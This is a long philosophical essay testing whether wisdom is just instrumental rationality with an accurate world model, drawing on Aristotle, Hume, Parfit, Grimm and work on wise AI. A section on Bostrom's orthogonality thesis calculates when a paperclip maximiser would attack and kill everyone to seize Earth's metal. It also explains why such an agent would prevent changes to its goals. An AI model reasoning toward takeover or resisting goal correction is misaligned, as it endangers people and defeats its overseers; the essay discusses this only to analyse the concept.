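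Fileva and Tresan (2012), in *Wisdom Beyond Rationality*, argue that justification is too weak a standard for moral beliefs in particular. They imagine a man, Smith, who reads a seemingly decisive argument that people should kill innocents for their organs whenever this saves more lives. The argument contains a fallacy that is extremely hard to notice, and everyone Smith has reason to trust on moral questions accepts the conclusion. His belief is justified, so under Ryan's theory he can be wise while being ready to give up his own children. Fileva and Tresan reply that wisdom sometimes requires knowledge, even though this makes wisdom partly a matter of luck. They don't find this strange, since wisdom also depends on intelligence, which people are lucky to have.

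Whether Smith is a problem for the identity claim depends on whether his mistake is an error in his world model. If there are moral facts and a world model includes them, his model is inaccurate, and the identity claim correctly implies that he is not wise. If a world model covers only how things are and what would follow from an action, his model may be accurate. If he also wants above all to save as many lives as possible, he then meets the lean account's standard, and the identity claim has the same problem as Ryan's theory.

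Fileva and Tresan also complain that Ryan does not explain most of her kinds of rationality. They ask why she speaks of "moral rationality" when "morality" would do, and suspect that the word "rationality" unifies the theory in name only. The identity claim avoids this criticism because it uses one kind of practical rationality and defines it.

Critics offer several counterexamples to the requirement of wide learning. Gandhi, the Roman historian Tacitus and the psychiatrist Leslie Farber were all wise, they say, but none of them seems to have had justified beliefs about everything from art to geography. An undercover police officer or a single parent in sudden financial trouble may be wise to put off studying such things. Sharon Ryan includes academic subjects because she thinks a theory concerned only with living well would count too many people as wise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia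 of Philosophy's 2026 entry, the philosopher Shane Ryan replies that a stricter standard than justified belief would also limit how many people count as wise. He also doubts that knowing a little more chemistry makes anyone wiser.

A world model can be accurate without being complete, so the identity claim does not require Gandhi to study geography. But accuracy alone is too easy to achieve. Ryan's entry describes a very cautious person who knows only a few unimportant things and never claims to know more. She makes no mistakes, but nobody would go to her for advice. A defender of the identity claim has to say that a wise person's model covers whatever bears on her ends. Gandhi meets this requirement, and most cautious people who know very little do not. However, someone with very modest ends could still meet it while knowing very little.

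Another of their cases concerns a colonel with orders to send his troops up a hill. He has good reason to think that obeying would be immoral and that disobeying would land him in prison and disgrace his family. On Ryan's theory, he should be both morally and practically rational, but he cannot be both. Ryan anticipated such conflicts and says that her theory does not rank the kinds of rationality, but that a wise person will have justified beliefs about what is more important and will be committed to doing what is best. Fileva and Tresan ask what "best" means. If it refers to a further kind of rationality, that kind should have been the basis of the theory. If it refers to something other than rationality, wisdom is not just rationality. And if it means "what a wise person would choose", the theory is circular.

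This is a strong objection to Ryan, but defenders of the identity claim can answer it. An agent that maximises expected utility puts everything it cares about on one scale. Suppose the colonel thinks the attack has a 60 per cent chance of destroying his unit. If he gives that loss a utility of −100 and his own disgrace −40, obeying has an expected utility of −60, so he should disobey. If he gives the loss of his unit only −50, obeying has an expected utility of −30, so he should obey. The calculation settles the conflict in both cases, but the identity claim implies that a colonel with the second set of utilities would also be wise, provided his beliefs were accurate, while Ryan's theory at least implies that there is something wrong with him.

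Fileva and Tresan suspect that wisdom consists of a capacity for judgement and certain strengths of character, rather than a set of beliefs and commitments. Their example is Farber, who hosted a discussion group for what he called "real talk". One day a professor spoke about obligation and the good without addressing any problem that a person might face. Farber listened politely for about twenty minutes, cleared his throat, waved, and then interrupted to tell the professor that he did not seem to have asked himself what his own terms meant. Fileva and Tresan doubt that anyone could have justified beliefs about exactly how long to wait before interrupting. They compare Farber's judgement to musical ability, and add that he needed courage to act on it.

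The lean account can accommodate most of this, since it allows for judgements that nobody could put into words. As for courage, if Farber had decided to speak and then lost his nerve, he would have been instrumentally irrational, like the smoker who takes no steps to quit. The story is also weak evidence about wisdom, because it comes from a colleague's introduction to one of Farber's books, and a guest who put more weight on courtesy might have thought Farber a rude host.

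They also remark that wisdom, unlike most good qualities, seems impossible to misuse or to have too much of. An intelligent person may commit fraud, and a witty one may humiliate others. Instrumental rationality with an accurate world model is easy to misuse, so on this view it cannot be the same thing as wisdom. This is a stronger objection to the identity claim than any of the cases above.

Ryan defends her theory in *A Deeper Defense of the Deep Rationality Theory of Wisdom* (2017), her reply to Fileva and Tresan. She cites evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified when it fits the believer's evidence. This clarifies one of her terms but does not by itself deal with the case of Smith, whose evidence does support his terrible conclusion.

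### Thin and broad rationality

Psychologists have their own version of this dispute. Stanovich uses the political theorist Jon Elster's distinction between thin and broad theories of rationality. On a thin theory, a person is rational if her actions make sense given her beliefs and desires, whatever those are. On a broad theory, her beliefs and desires must also be reasonable. The identity claim falls between the two, because it sets a standard for beliefs but not for desires.

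Stanovich thinks thin rationality is not enough. People get many of their desires from evolution, upbringing and advertising, and someone could spend her life efficiently pursuing goals that do her no good. But a psychologist who wants to evaluate desires needs a standard beyond his own taste. Stanovich addresses this problem partly by using second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, an idea the philosopher Harry Frankfurt had made well known.

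Consider a smoker who prefers smoking (S) to not smoking (N), but wishes she had the opposite preference. Writing ≻ for "is preferred to", her two preferences are:

First-order: S ≻ N

Second-order: (N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N)

Under a thin theory, she does nothing wrong when she lights a cigarette. Stanovich sees the conflict between her preferences as a sign that she has not fully worked out what she wants. He does not assume that the second-order preference should always take priority, and there are good reasons not to. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn wants to help Jim escape from slavery, but thinks that a better boy would want to turn Jim in. Most readers are glad that Huck follows his first-order preference.

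The identity claim can account for much of this, because a second-order preference is still a preference. Suppose the smoker values a week of smoking at 5 and a week without it at 3, and that a treatment would remove her craving. If those were her only preferences, she would refuse the treatment. Now suppose having a desire she approves of is worth an extra *w* each week. She should take the treatment if *w* is more than 2, because 3 + *w* is then more than 5. Changing what she wants is then a means to something else she wants, so an instrumental reasoner can recommend it.

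Second-order preferences don't help with someone who has terrible desires and is content with them. The madman at the nuclear button may want to start a war and be glad that he wants to. The same goes for Derek Parfit's imagined man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, if he approves of his indifference. A broad theory that condemns them needs a standard beyond what the agent would endorse. Stanovich's version faults people whose desires conflict with the desires they want to have, and the lean account can treat most of those people as having failed to serve their own ends.

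### Strategies for problems that defeat calculation

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, define wisdom by the problems it helps to solve. The final version of this opinion article appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February, and its eleven contributors include the psychologist Igor Grossmann, who studies wisdom, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom," Johnson and colleagues write, because every problem would have a correct answer and come with the information needed to find it. Real problems are often intractable, meaning that analytic techniques such as optimisation do not work on them. The table lists the seven kinds of intractable problem they describe and shows how each would affect a calculation of expected utility.

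| Kind of problem | Why it is intractable | What the calculation lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | Conflicting values do not fit on one scale | A single utility for each outcome |
| Transformative | An outcome may change what the agent prefers | A utility function that stays the same |
| Radically uncertain | The agent cannot list the possible outcomes | Some of the outcomes |
| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start have large effects later | Useful probabilities for distant outcomes |
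| Non-stationary | The process behind events keeps changing | Probabilities based on past frequencies |
| Out of distribution | The situation is far beyond past experience | Relevant data for the probabilities |
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer takes infeasible resources | Enough time and memory |

People handle such problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, which produce a possible answer. Many of these are heuristics, simple rules that use only a little of the available information, such as "avoid the worst case". Others involve telling a story about how events might unfold, or using a formal procedure such as a medical risk score. But people have many strategies, and these often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" contradicts "he who hesitates is lost", though each is good advice on some occasions.

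A wise person therefore also needs metacognitive strategies to manage other strategies. These help a person seek better information, resolve conflicts between strategies, and check whether the result is sensible. The article illustrates each use with an invented person. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost and asks why, and he has to check whether he has the facts this exercise needs. Daphne, an eminent cardiologist, has to choose between trusting her own judgement and trusting a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. Willa tells her quarrelling children to compromise over money for the sake of their relationship, but she would question that advice if one child were taking advantage of the other.

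Johnson and colleagues call the skills that matter most here "perspectival metacognition". These skills include knowing the limits of one's knowledge, imagining different ways events could go, noticing how a situation differs from earlier ones, and balancing people's interests. Like Ruthenis's wise person, Daphne reaches an answer and then asks how far she should trust answers of that kind.

### How far this account is a rival to the identity claim

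Much of what Johnson and colleagues describe is what instrumental rationality requires of a bounded agent. Suppose Daphne would diagnose correctly 70 per cent of the time on her own and 85 per cent after talking to her colleague, and that a correct diagnosis is worth 100 and a wrong one 0. Asking him is then worth 15, minus the value of the time it takes. Humility here is a good means to an end she already has. She may not be able to work out the figures, but a habit of asking in such situations would get her most of the benefit.

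The same holds for most of the table. An agent with unlimited computing power would have no computationally explosive problems. Better data would help with unfamiliar situations and with some changing ones. Even a very good forecaster would be uncertain about chaotic situations, but an accurate world model can include that uncertainty. In these cases the article explains how a limited agent can approximate the rationality that the identity claim describes.

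Incommensurable and transformative problems are different because more computing power and better data would not remove them. Suppose a woman judges neither life as a musician nor life as a lawyer to be better. If she valued them equally, an extra $1,000 in a lawyer's salary would make her prefer law. It does not, so she does not value them equally either. No utility function can represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Deciding whether to have a child may be a transformative problem. Someone could predict perfectly how parenthood would change her preferences and still not know whether to judge the decision by her present preferences or her later ones.

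Johnson and colleagues suggest that in such cases the goal of reasoning is to see the situation as clearly as possible by comparing and coordinating different interpretations of it, rather than to find the single correct answer. This is a real alternative to the identity claim, but they do not explain what makes one way of coordinating interpretations wiser than another. The problem appears in their own example of Willa. They say that wisdom helps her with an incommensurable trade-off, but she tells her children that their relationship matters more than the money. If she is right, the relationship and the money can be compared.

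Johnson and colleagues also say that metacognition is not all of wisdom, since most psychological models include concern for others and the common good. They suggest that this concern may often be the best policy even for a self-interested person, because that person will meet the same partners again and has a reputation to protect. If so, the lean account could include it as a means to that person's own goals.

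How often this works depends on how likely people are to meet again. Suppose a shopkeeper makes 3 from each honest sale to a customer, or can cheat him once for 10 and never see him again. If the customer returns with probability *p* after each honest sale, honesty earns her an expected 3/(1 − *p*), which is more than 10 only if *p* is above 0.7. A self-interested shopkeeper should therefore deal honestly with her neighbours and cheat a tourist if nobody will find out. If wisdom includes concern for others, as it does in most of these models, a wise shopkeeper would be honest with the tourist too.

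A late draft of the article notes that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and expresses the hope that wise AI systems would too. This correlation does not show that the metacognition causes the concern, since both might come from the same upbringing. The draft's open questions include whether someone could use wise AI for malicious ends. If wisdom were only skill in managing strategies, it is hard to see what would prevent this.

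## The view that wisdom requires good ends

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness (*deinotes*), the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has set, from practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the excellence of deliberating well about how to live. He praises cleverness when the goal is noble and dismisses it as "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. He holds that practical wisdom requires cleverness, but concludes that nobody can be practically wise without also being good.

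What Aristotle calls cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, is very close to instrumental rationality with an accurate world model, because nobody reliably achieves a goal while holding false beliefs about how to reach it. If he is right that wisdom is more than cleverness, then wisdom is not just instrumental rationality, even with an accurate world model.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

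Aristotle describes a bad man who is clever and gets what he set out to get. In one sense the man has deliberated correctly, but he has won himself "a great evil", and Aristotle thinks that deliberating well must lead to something good. Suppose a man forges his mother's will so that he inherits her house instead of his sister, and nobody ever suspects him. He foresaw that he would lose his sister's affection and he minds very little, so a defender of the lean account cannot say that he miscalculated and will regret it. Because his beliefs were accurate and his plan worked, the lean account gives no grounds for faulting him, whereas Aristotle can fault him for aiming at the wrong thing.

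Aristotle ties wisdom to goodness because practical reasoning has to start from a premise about what is best. He thinks that only a good person gets this premise right, since wickedness gives people false views about it. Similarly, he thinks pleasure and pain can ruin a person's judgement about what to do, though not about the angles of a triangle.

This is persuasive about people whose appetites mislead them, but less so about the forger, who may know what a decent man would do in his place. Aristotle has to say that the forger does not really know that decency is better, which is hard to show without assuming that anyone who knew it would act on it.

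He also contrasts wisdom with skill. A pianist who plays a wrong note on purpose is a better pianist than one who plays it by accident, but someone who knowingly does wrong is less wise than someone who does wrong by mistake. Fileva and Tresan remark that wisdom, unlike most good qualities, seems impossible to misuse. This contrast would explain why, because anyone who misused wisdom would show that she lacked it.

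Good character also needs wisdom. Aristotle says that children and animals can be naturally brave or just, but that without reason these qualities do harm, as a strong body without sight stumbles badly. A naturally generous woman might keep lending money to a friend who gambles it away. She mainly needs to know particular facts, and Aristotle thinks this knowledge comes with experience, which is why young people can be good mathematicians but not practically wise. In his example, someone who knows that chicken is wholesome is more likely to make people healthy than someone who knows that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light. These points amount to saying that a wise person has a detailed and accurate world model, which is compatible with the lean account.

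### Whether virtue or wisdom sets the end

Aristotle does not make clear how large a part wisdom itself plays in choosing good ends. In VI.12 he writes that virtue gives a person the right target and practical wisdom finds the way to reach it, and he repeats the division in VI.13. These passages appear to limit wisdom to finding means. But in VI.5 he credits the statesman Pericles with practical wisdom because Pericles could see what was good for himself and for people in general, and in VI.9 he seems to call practical wisdom the "true apprehension" of the end.

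In *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011), the philosopher Jessica Moss defends the view that virtue sets the end. According to Hämäläinen's *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, Moss thinks that people who have practised acting well come to enjoy it. Their imagination then draws on these pleasant experiences to present further good actions as attractive, which gives them an end to desire. Reason may do no more than label this end "good" so that they can deliberate about how to reach it. Passages elsewhere in the *Ethics* appear to support this view. In Book III, for example, Aristotle says that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, only about how.

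On the rival reading, a person needs reason to recognise which ends are good. Hämäläinen traces this reading to Aspasius, a commentator of the second century AD, and defends it himself. He points out that Aristotle expects desire to obey reason, and that proper virtue is more than a habit of enjoying the right things. A man who eats moderately only because he has come to like small meals is not yet virtuous, because he must also understand how moderation contributes to a good life. Hämäläinen does not rely on the line in VI.9, because its grammar is ambiguous. It can mean that wisdom is a true conception of the end or of the means to it, and he prefers the reading on which it refers to the means.

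Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, also holds that thought helps settle the end. He reads "choice" in Aristotle broadly, as related to different specifications of the human end, so that a self-indulgent man's choices reveal his misconceptions about what life is for. Someone who wants to live well, for instance, has to decide whether that means being admired or having good friends before she can look for ways to achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry cites the philosopher John McDowell for the related idea that a wise person sees what she ought to do when virtues such as courage and humility seem to conflict. *Desire, Reason, and Intellect in Nicomachean Ethics 6* (2024) takes an intermediate position, that practical intellect, rather than step-by-step reasoning or trained desire, sets the goal by directly perceiving a particular action as worth choosing for its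 own sake.

Moss's reading comes closest to the identity claim because it makes finding means the proper work of wisdom. Even on this reading, the forger's skill at finding means is only cleverness, because he lacks the good character that would turn it into wisdom. On the rival reading, he also lacks an understanding of what a good life is. Aristotle would therefore reject the identity claim on either reading.

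### Kekes and Tiberius on the good life

Some recent philosophers accept Aristotle's connection between wisdom and good ends but not the rest of his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2026 entry quotes John Kekes, who wrote in 1983 that a wise man knows how to construct a pattern that is likely to lead to a good life, given the human situation. The lean account covers constructing a pattern, since that is planning. But by a good life Kekes means more than one that suits the person living it, so the forger's life might not be good even if it suits him.

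In a 2008 book, Valerie Tiberius holds that a wise person must live the sort of life she could sincerely endorse on reflection. Suppose a woman values her friends above her job but has not seen them for a year because she works every weekend. If she is wise, she will notice the conflict and change how she lives. A defender of the lean account can say the same, because the woman is failing to serve her own ends.

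Tiberius is closer to the identity claim than Kekes or Aristotle, since her standard is a person's own considered values. If endorsement were all that mattered, a forger who reviewed his life and sincerely approved of it would meet that standard. But Tiberius also thinks that wise people examine themselves honestly and courageously, which would exclude a forger who avoids thinking about his sister, but not one who has thought about her at length and is still content.

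### Grimm's three kinds of knowledge

Grimm (2015) gives the most detailed of these accounts in *Wisdom*. He argues that a wise person knows how to live well, which takes at least three kinds of knowledge: what is good for well-being, where one stands in relation to it, and how to attain it. In Grimm's view, Socrates had all three. He knew that understanding justice, goodness and beauty was important, he knew that he did not yet understand them, and his strategy was to question everyone he could find. Grimm is describing people on the way to complete wisdom, so he allows that one person can be wiser than another even if neither is completely wise.

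The identity claim can account for the strategy. Grimm's example is the Stoics, who thought tranquillity was central to a good life. They advised people to achieve it by not desiring what they could not control, and to weaken those desires by picturing how easily they could lose their health or reputation. An agent that chose its means well would follow this advice if it wanted tranquillity and the advice worked.

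An accurate world model can also supply most of what a person needs to know about where she stands in relation to what is good for her. Grimm imagines a husband who rightly believes that a loving marriage is important to his well-being but wrongly believes that he has one. His selfishness has been damaging the marriage for years, and he does nothing about it because he has not noticed. His model of his own life is inaccurate, so the lean account correctly implies that he is not wise. Grimm also uses the requirement to know where one stands against Ryan's claim that someone trapped in a simulated world could be wise. Confucius in a simulated world would still know that friendship is good, but he would wrongly think that he had friends. Grimm admits that he is somewhat tempted to call Confucius wise anyway.

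Knowledge of what is good is harder for the lean account to explain. Grimm imagines someone who thinks that losing his job would be one of the worst things that could happen to him. When he loses it, he finds that he can struggle through, and he comes to see that losing his integrity, his friends or his health would have been much worse. The first discovery improves his world model by correcting his prediction about how he would cope. The second is about how much each of these things matters. On the lean account, if he had simply begun to care more about his integrity, his utility function would have changed, but there would be no grounds for calling the change an improvement.

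A defender could try replacing "what is good or important for well-being" with "what the agent wants". All three conditions would then fit the lean account. But Grimm says that his theory presumably requires objective facts about well-being. He observes that when we want advice about life, we avoid people whose priorities seem badly wrong, even if they are good at acting on them. He also suggests that philosophers have tended to lose interest in wisdom when they doubted that there were objective facts about well-being, as the logical positivists did in the twentieth century, though he says that confirming this would take serious historical work. The identity claim could meet all of Grimm's conditions if such facts exist and belong in a world model, but both assumptions are disputed.

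Grimm leaves open whose well-being matters. He quotes the naturalist Jane Goodall, who praises indigenous people for considering how a major decision would affect their descendants seven generations ahead. If Goodall is right, someone who planned perfectly but only for her own family would lack wisdom, because she would be aiming at the well-being of too few people.

### Whitcomb's two sages

Dennis Whitcomb offers counterexamples to the idea that a wise person must want to live well or be good. One is a severely depressed man who knows how to live well but wants only to stay in his room. Whitcomb would still take his advice. Whitcomb also contends that a deeply evil person could be wise. Such a person might be a retired swindler who understands exactly which friendships and habits make a life go well and gives his niece excellent advice about both, but who spent forty years ruining strangers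 without remorse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2026 entry repeats Ryan's reply that such a man, if he were wise, would try to get help, and adds that several traditions treat control over one's own mind as a mark of wisdom. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, for example, a sage is someone whose mind misfortune does not disturb. That is a fair description of an ideal, but severe depression is an illness, and many people would hesitate to say that a wise woman stops being wise when she falls ill. Perhaps she keeps her wisdom but cannot use it for a time, like a pianist with a broken wrist. This comparison would fit a woman who would want to live well if she recovered, but not a man who had never cared about living well.

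The same entry answers the evil sage example by separating wisdom from cleverness and intelligence. If wisdom is the highest human virtue, or among the highest, it seems incompatible with a deeply evil personality. This reply will not persuade Whitcomb, who thinks wisdom is a kind of knowledge and need not accept that it is a virtue in this sense.

A better reply starts from Whitcomb's own test, which is whether we would take the person's advice. The depressed man has no reason to mislead anyone, but a stranger who went to the swindler for advice might lose his savings, however much the swindler knew about good lives. If being wise partly means being someone others can safely turn to, then wisdom depends on character as well as knowledge. Whitcomb could answer that the swindler is wise but hides his wisdom from the stranger. That description also seems reasonable, so the case of the evil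 sage does not clearly refute either view.

Neither example supports the identity claim. Whitcomb's sages know how to live well, and he would not call them wise without that knowledge. Suppose the depressed man knew nothing about what makes a life good, wanted only to stay in his room, and did so efficiently. On the lean account, he would still be wise if his beliefs were accurate, but nobody would have reason to seek his advice. So people who say that wisdom requires good ends may mean, as Aristotle does, that a wise person has them, or only that she knows what they are. Grimm takes no final position. He thinks that thought and action go together in a wise person, but he is unsure whether anyone could have all three kinds of knowledge and fail to act on them.

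### The orthogonality thesis

Aristotle's clever bad man has an ordinary human vice, but in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considers minds whose ends might be much stranger. According to his orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a very intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible.

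Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His main reason for the thesis is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal, just as a program can find the quickest route to a hospital or to a bank that its user intends to rob. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

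David Hume's theory of motivation would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, so even a true belief about what is good would not change an agent's goals. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a very intelligent agent might have another desire strong enough to override them, or might never form those beliefs. The thesis concerns what is possible, not which goals an intelligent machine is likely to have or how hard it would be to give it good ones.

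Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers use "rationality" in a "normatively thicker" sense, as he puts it. His example is Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, and would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and says only that the man could still predict and plan impeccably. Likewise, he says that even if there were moral facts that moved every fully rational agent who understood them, an agent might be excellent at means-ends reasoning and lack whatever else it takes to understand them.

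Bostrom argues that instrumental rationality is compatible with almost any end, but he does not claim that wisdom is. Someone who thinks wisdom requires good ends can therefore accept his thesis. It creates difficulties only for someone who identifies wisdom with instrumental rationality and also expects wise agents to have decent goals.

### Three statements that cannot all be true

The conflict is between three statements, each of which many people find plausible:

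- **The identity claim:** Wisdom is instrumental rationality with an accurate world model and nothing more.
- **The any-end claim:** An agent can have perfect instrumental rationality, and an accurate world model, whatever its final end is.
- **The good-ends requirement:** A wise agent does not pursue worthless or ruinous ends.

If the any-end claim is true, an agent could have accurate beliefs and reason perfectly towards a ruinous end. The identity claim implies that this agent is wise, but the good-ends requirement implies that it is not. The any-end claim goes slightly further than Bostrom's thesis because it includes an accurate world model. Without that addition, someone could accept all three statements by saying that any agent with a ruinous end must have a false belief.

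A perfectly efficient paperclip maximiser makes the conflict easier to see. Its utility is the number of paperclips, so it gives no weight to human deaths. Suppose it can run a factory alongside people, which will certainly produce a billion paperclips. Or it can try to seize all the metal on Earth, killing everyone, which will produce a trillion paperclips if it succeeds and none if people stop it. The expected number of paperclips from seizing the metal is a trillion multiplied by the chance of success, which is more than a billion whenever that chance is above 1 in 1,000. The maximiser will therefore attack if its chance is higher than that and keep to its factory if it is lower.

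The maximiser can predict exactly how much people will suffer and what they will say about it. It checks its own reasoning as carefully as any of the wise people in Ruthenis's examples, and it plans very far ahead. It also meets a version of two of Grimm's conditions, since it knows how many paperclips there are and how to get more. It is also unlikely to reconsider its goal. Bostrom points out that an agent will usually do more for its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent them from changing. He lists exceptions, such as an agent that makes honouring its commitments a final goal so that others will trade with it, but that agent makes the change to serve its old goals.

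| What to give up | Who gives it up | Is the paperclip maximiser wise? |
|---|---|---|
| The identity claim | Aristotle, Grimm, Jordan Arel | No, because its end is worthless |
| The any-end claim | Critics of the orthogonality thesis | No such agent could exist |
| The good-ends requirement | Chris Leong | It could be |

Jordan Arel, who writes about using AI to increase the amount of wisdom in the world, gives up the identity claim. He defines wisdom as having good goals, including both final goals and the smaller goals that lead to them. He accepts that any amount of intelligence can serve any goal, so he can describe the maximiser as extremely intelligent and completely unwise. (Chang, too, accepts that capable systems can have bad goals and denies that capability amounts to wisdom.)

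Arel's difficulty is saying what makes a final goal good. He lists several features of a good goal, including that it covers everything the agent wants and is achievable without excessive risk. The maximiser's goal seems to have both features, since paperclips are all it wants and it takes only the risks worth taking. Another feature on Arel's list rules the goal out, namely that achieving a good goal leaves everyone else about as glad as they could be. This is a requirement to consider other people, and no amount of skill in pursuing paperclips would satisfy it. Arel also leaves open whether "good" means good in some ultimate sense or by human standards, and he acknowledges that the two could differ.

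Chris Leong, who is interested in AI advisers that would help people make wise decisions, does not think wisdom requires good ends. In a commentary on Johnson and colleagues' article, he is sceptical of their hope that machines with wise metacognition would care about the common good, because he accepts the orthogonality thesis and sees no reason why it would not apply to wisdom. He adds that whatever makes an AI system wiser might in practice also improve its goals, though this would be far from a complete solution. Leong does not claim that wisdom is just instrumental rationality with an accurate world model, but anyone who does, and who accepts that instrumental rationality can serve any end, has to agree with him that a wise agent could have terrible goals.

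This position is consistent and does not require a theory of what is good. But it means that calling something wise no longer recommends it. Ordinarily, most people who heard the maximiser described as wise would assume it was safe to have nearby.

That leaves the any-end claim, which critics of the orthogonality thesis deny. Whether their denial helps to defend the identity claim depends on why the maximiser is impossible. If an agent needs some further faculty to recognise that paperclips are worthless, then wisdom involves that faculty as well as instrumental rationality, and the identity claim is false. The defence works only if there are facts about what is worth pursuing, an accurate world model has to include them, and an agent that fully understood them would be moved to act on them. Someone who accepts all three assumptions can say that the maximiser's world model was never accurate.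 The last assumption, at least, seems to need a good deal of argument, since the thief in an ordinary crime novel knows that stealing is wrong and steals anyway.

### How much of the dispute is about the word

Leong and Arel's dispute about the paperclip maximiser may be only about the word "wise". They could agree about everything the maximiser would do, and both accept that great intelligence can serve a terrible goal. If they stopped using the word and spoke only of how well an agent pursues its goals and how good those goals are, it is not clear that they would still disagree about the maximiser.

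Grimm cites some evidence about what people ordinarily mean by "wisdom". In a 2002 survey, the psychologist Delroy Paulhus and colleagues asked North American students and adults to name intelligent people and wise people. The people named as intelligent were mostly scientists, politicians and inventors, such as Albert Einstein and Bill Gates. Those named as wise were moral or spiritual leaders, such as Gandhi, Jesus and the Buddha. Oprah Winfrey was the only person on both lists.

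If people meant by "wise" only that someone has accurate beliefs and reaches her goals, we would expect more overlap, and probably a few successful generals and financiers among the people named. The survey therefore counts against the identity claim as a description of ordinary usage. It is not conclusive, because people asked for an example tend to name someone famous, and a typical example of wisdom can have features that wisdom doesn't require. Typical birds can fly, for instance, but penguins are birds too. A more direct test would be to describe Whitcomb's evil sage to people and ask whether he is wise.

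Grimm also notes that people speak of a wise stock analyst or a wise gardener without implying that they are wise in general. The lean account seems much better suited to this narrower use, where the field already determines the goal. A wise stock analyst knows what matters for the performance of shares, and we can call them wise in this sense without deciding whether making money is a good way to spend a life. Grimm thinks that someone who knew only what was good for snails would be wise about snails but not wise overall. By the same reasoning, the maximiser is at most wise about paperclips.

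A defender of the identity claim can accept all this and propose using "wisdom" as a technical term for instrumental rationality with an accurate world model. This is legitimate as long as they do not also rely on the word's ordinary meaning, but it is easy to switch between the two meanings without noticing. Someone might argue that a sufficiently capable agent will be wise, that wise agents do not pursue ruinous ends, and that a sufficiently capable agent will therefore not pursue ruinous ends. The first premise is most plausible if "wise" has its technical meaning, and the second if it has its ordinary one. If "wise" means the same thing in both, at least one premise needs an argument that the definition does not provide.

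People who agreed on a definition of wisdom could still disagree about whether the forger's ends are worse than his sister's by any standard other than someone's preferences, and about whether better reasoning would have led him to give up his ends.

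## Whether reasoning can choose final ends

The forger reasoned well about how to get his mother's house. Whether he could also have reasoned his way to wanting something better depends on how much reasoning can change a final end. David Hume thought reasoning could do very little to change one, and most later writers on the question defend or attack his view.

### Hume on reason and desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and the arithmetic would not move him if he did not care about paying. Reasoning from experience shows which causes have which effects, but someone who is indifferent to both has no use for the information. Desire supplies the impulse and reason directs it. He adds that reason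 cannot hold a desire back either, since only a contrary impulse could do that. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", where "passions" means desires and emotions.

Hume also argues that passions, including desires, cannot be false. A belief represents the world and may get it wrong, but anger, like height, represents nothing. A passion can therefore be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit that he wrongly expects to be delicious, or it may lead him to choose means that will not work. Even then, Hume says, it is strictly the judgement that is unreasonable, not the passion. On this view, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger does nothing contrary to reason if he has made neither mistake.

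Inaccurate beliefs and badly chosen means are also the only faults the lean account recognises, but Hume does not say that wisdom consists of avoiding them. He observes that benevolence, love of life and kindness to children are often so calm that people mistake them for reason, and that what we call strength of mind is the calm passions prevailing over the violent ones. A follower of Hume could say that a wise woman differs from the forger in what she feels. This would be consistent with Hume's theory of reason, but it would mean giving up the claim that wisdom is just instrumental rationality with an accurate world model, because two people with the same beliefs and skill could then differ in wisdom.

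### Future-Tuesday-Indifference

Derek Parfit argues that a preference can be irrational without resting on any mistake of fact. He imagines a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, who would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. The man knows how much it will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit argues that the day of the week is no reason to prefer agony, and that preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational.

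An instrumental reasoner can find one fault with him. Suppose he has booked the mild operation for Wednesday. On Monday he would pay £10 to exchange it for the agonising one on Tuesday, which does not trouble him in advance. On Tuesday morning he would pay another £10 to change back, leaving him with the original operation and £20 less. But if he foresaw this, he could keep his money, or he could sign a contract on Monday that stopped him from changing back. With the contract, he would have planned efficiently for his own agony, and his plan would pass both of Hume's tests.

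The philosopher Sharon Street defends a version of this man. Richard Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) summarises her argument and replies to it. Street points out that if the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in sharp conflict, so she considers someone who stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. She argues that he no longer seems so irrational when we picture his life in detail, because on Tuesdays he feels pain but is detached from it, rather like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, and hardly suffers.

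Chappell replies that such a man has not shown any indifference to suffering. He proposes a test in which the man chooses between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday. On that Tuesday, he would be tricked into thinking it was Wednesday, so his detachment would never begin. If the man chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering whatever the day. Otherwise, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

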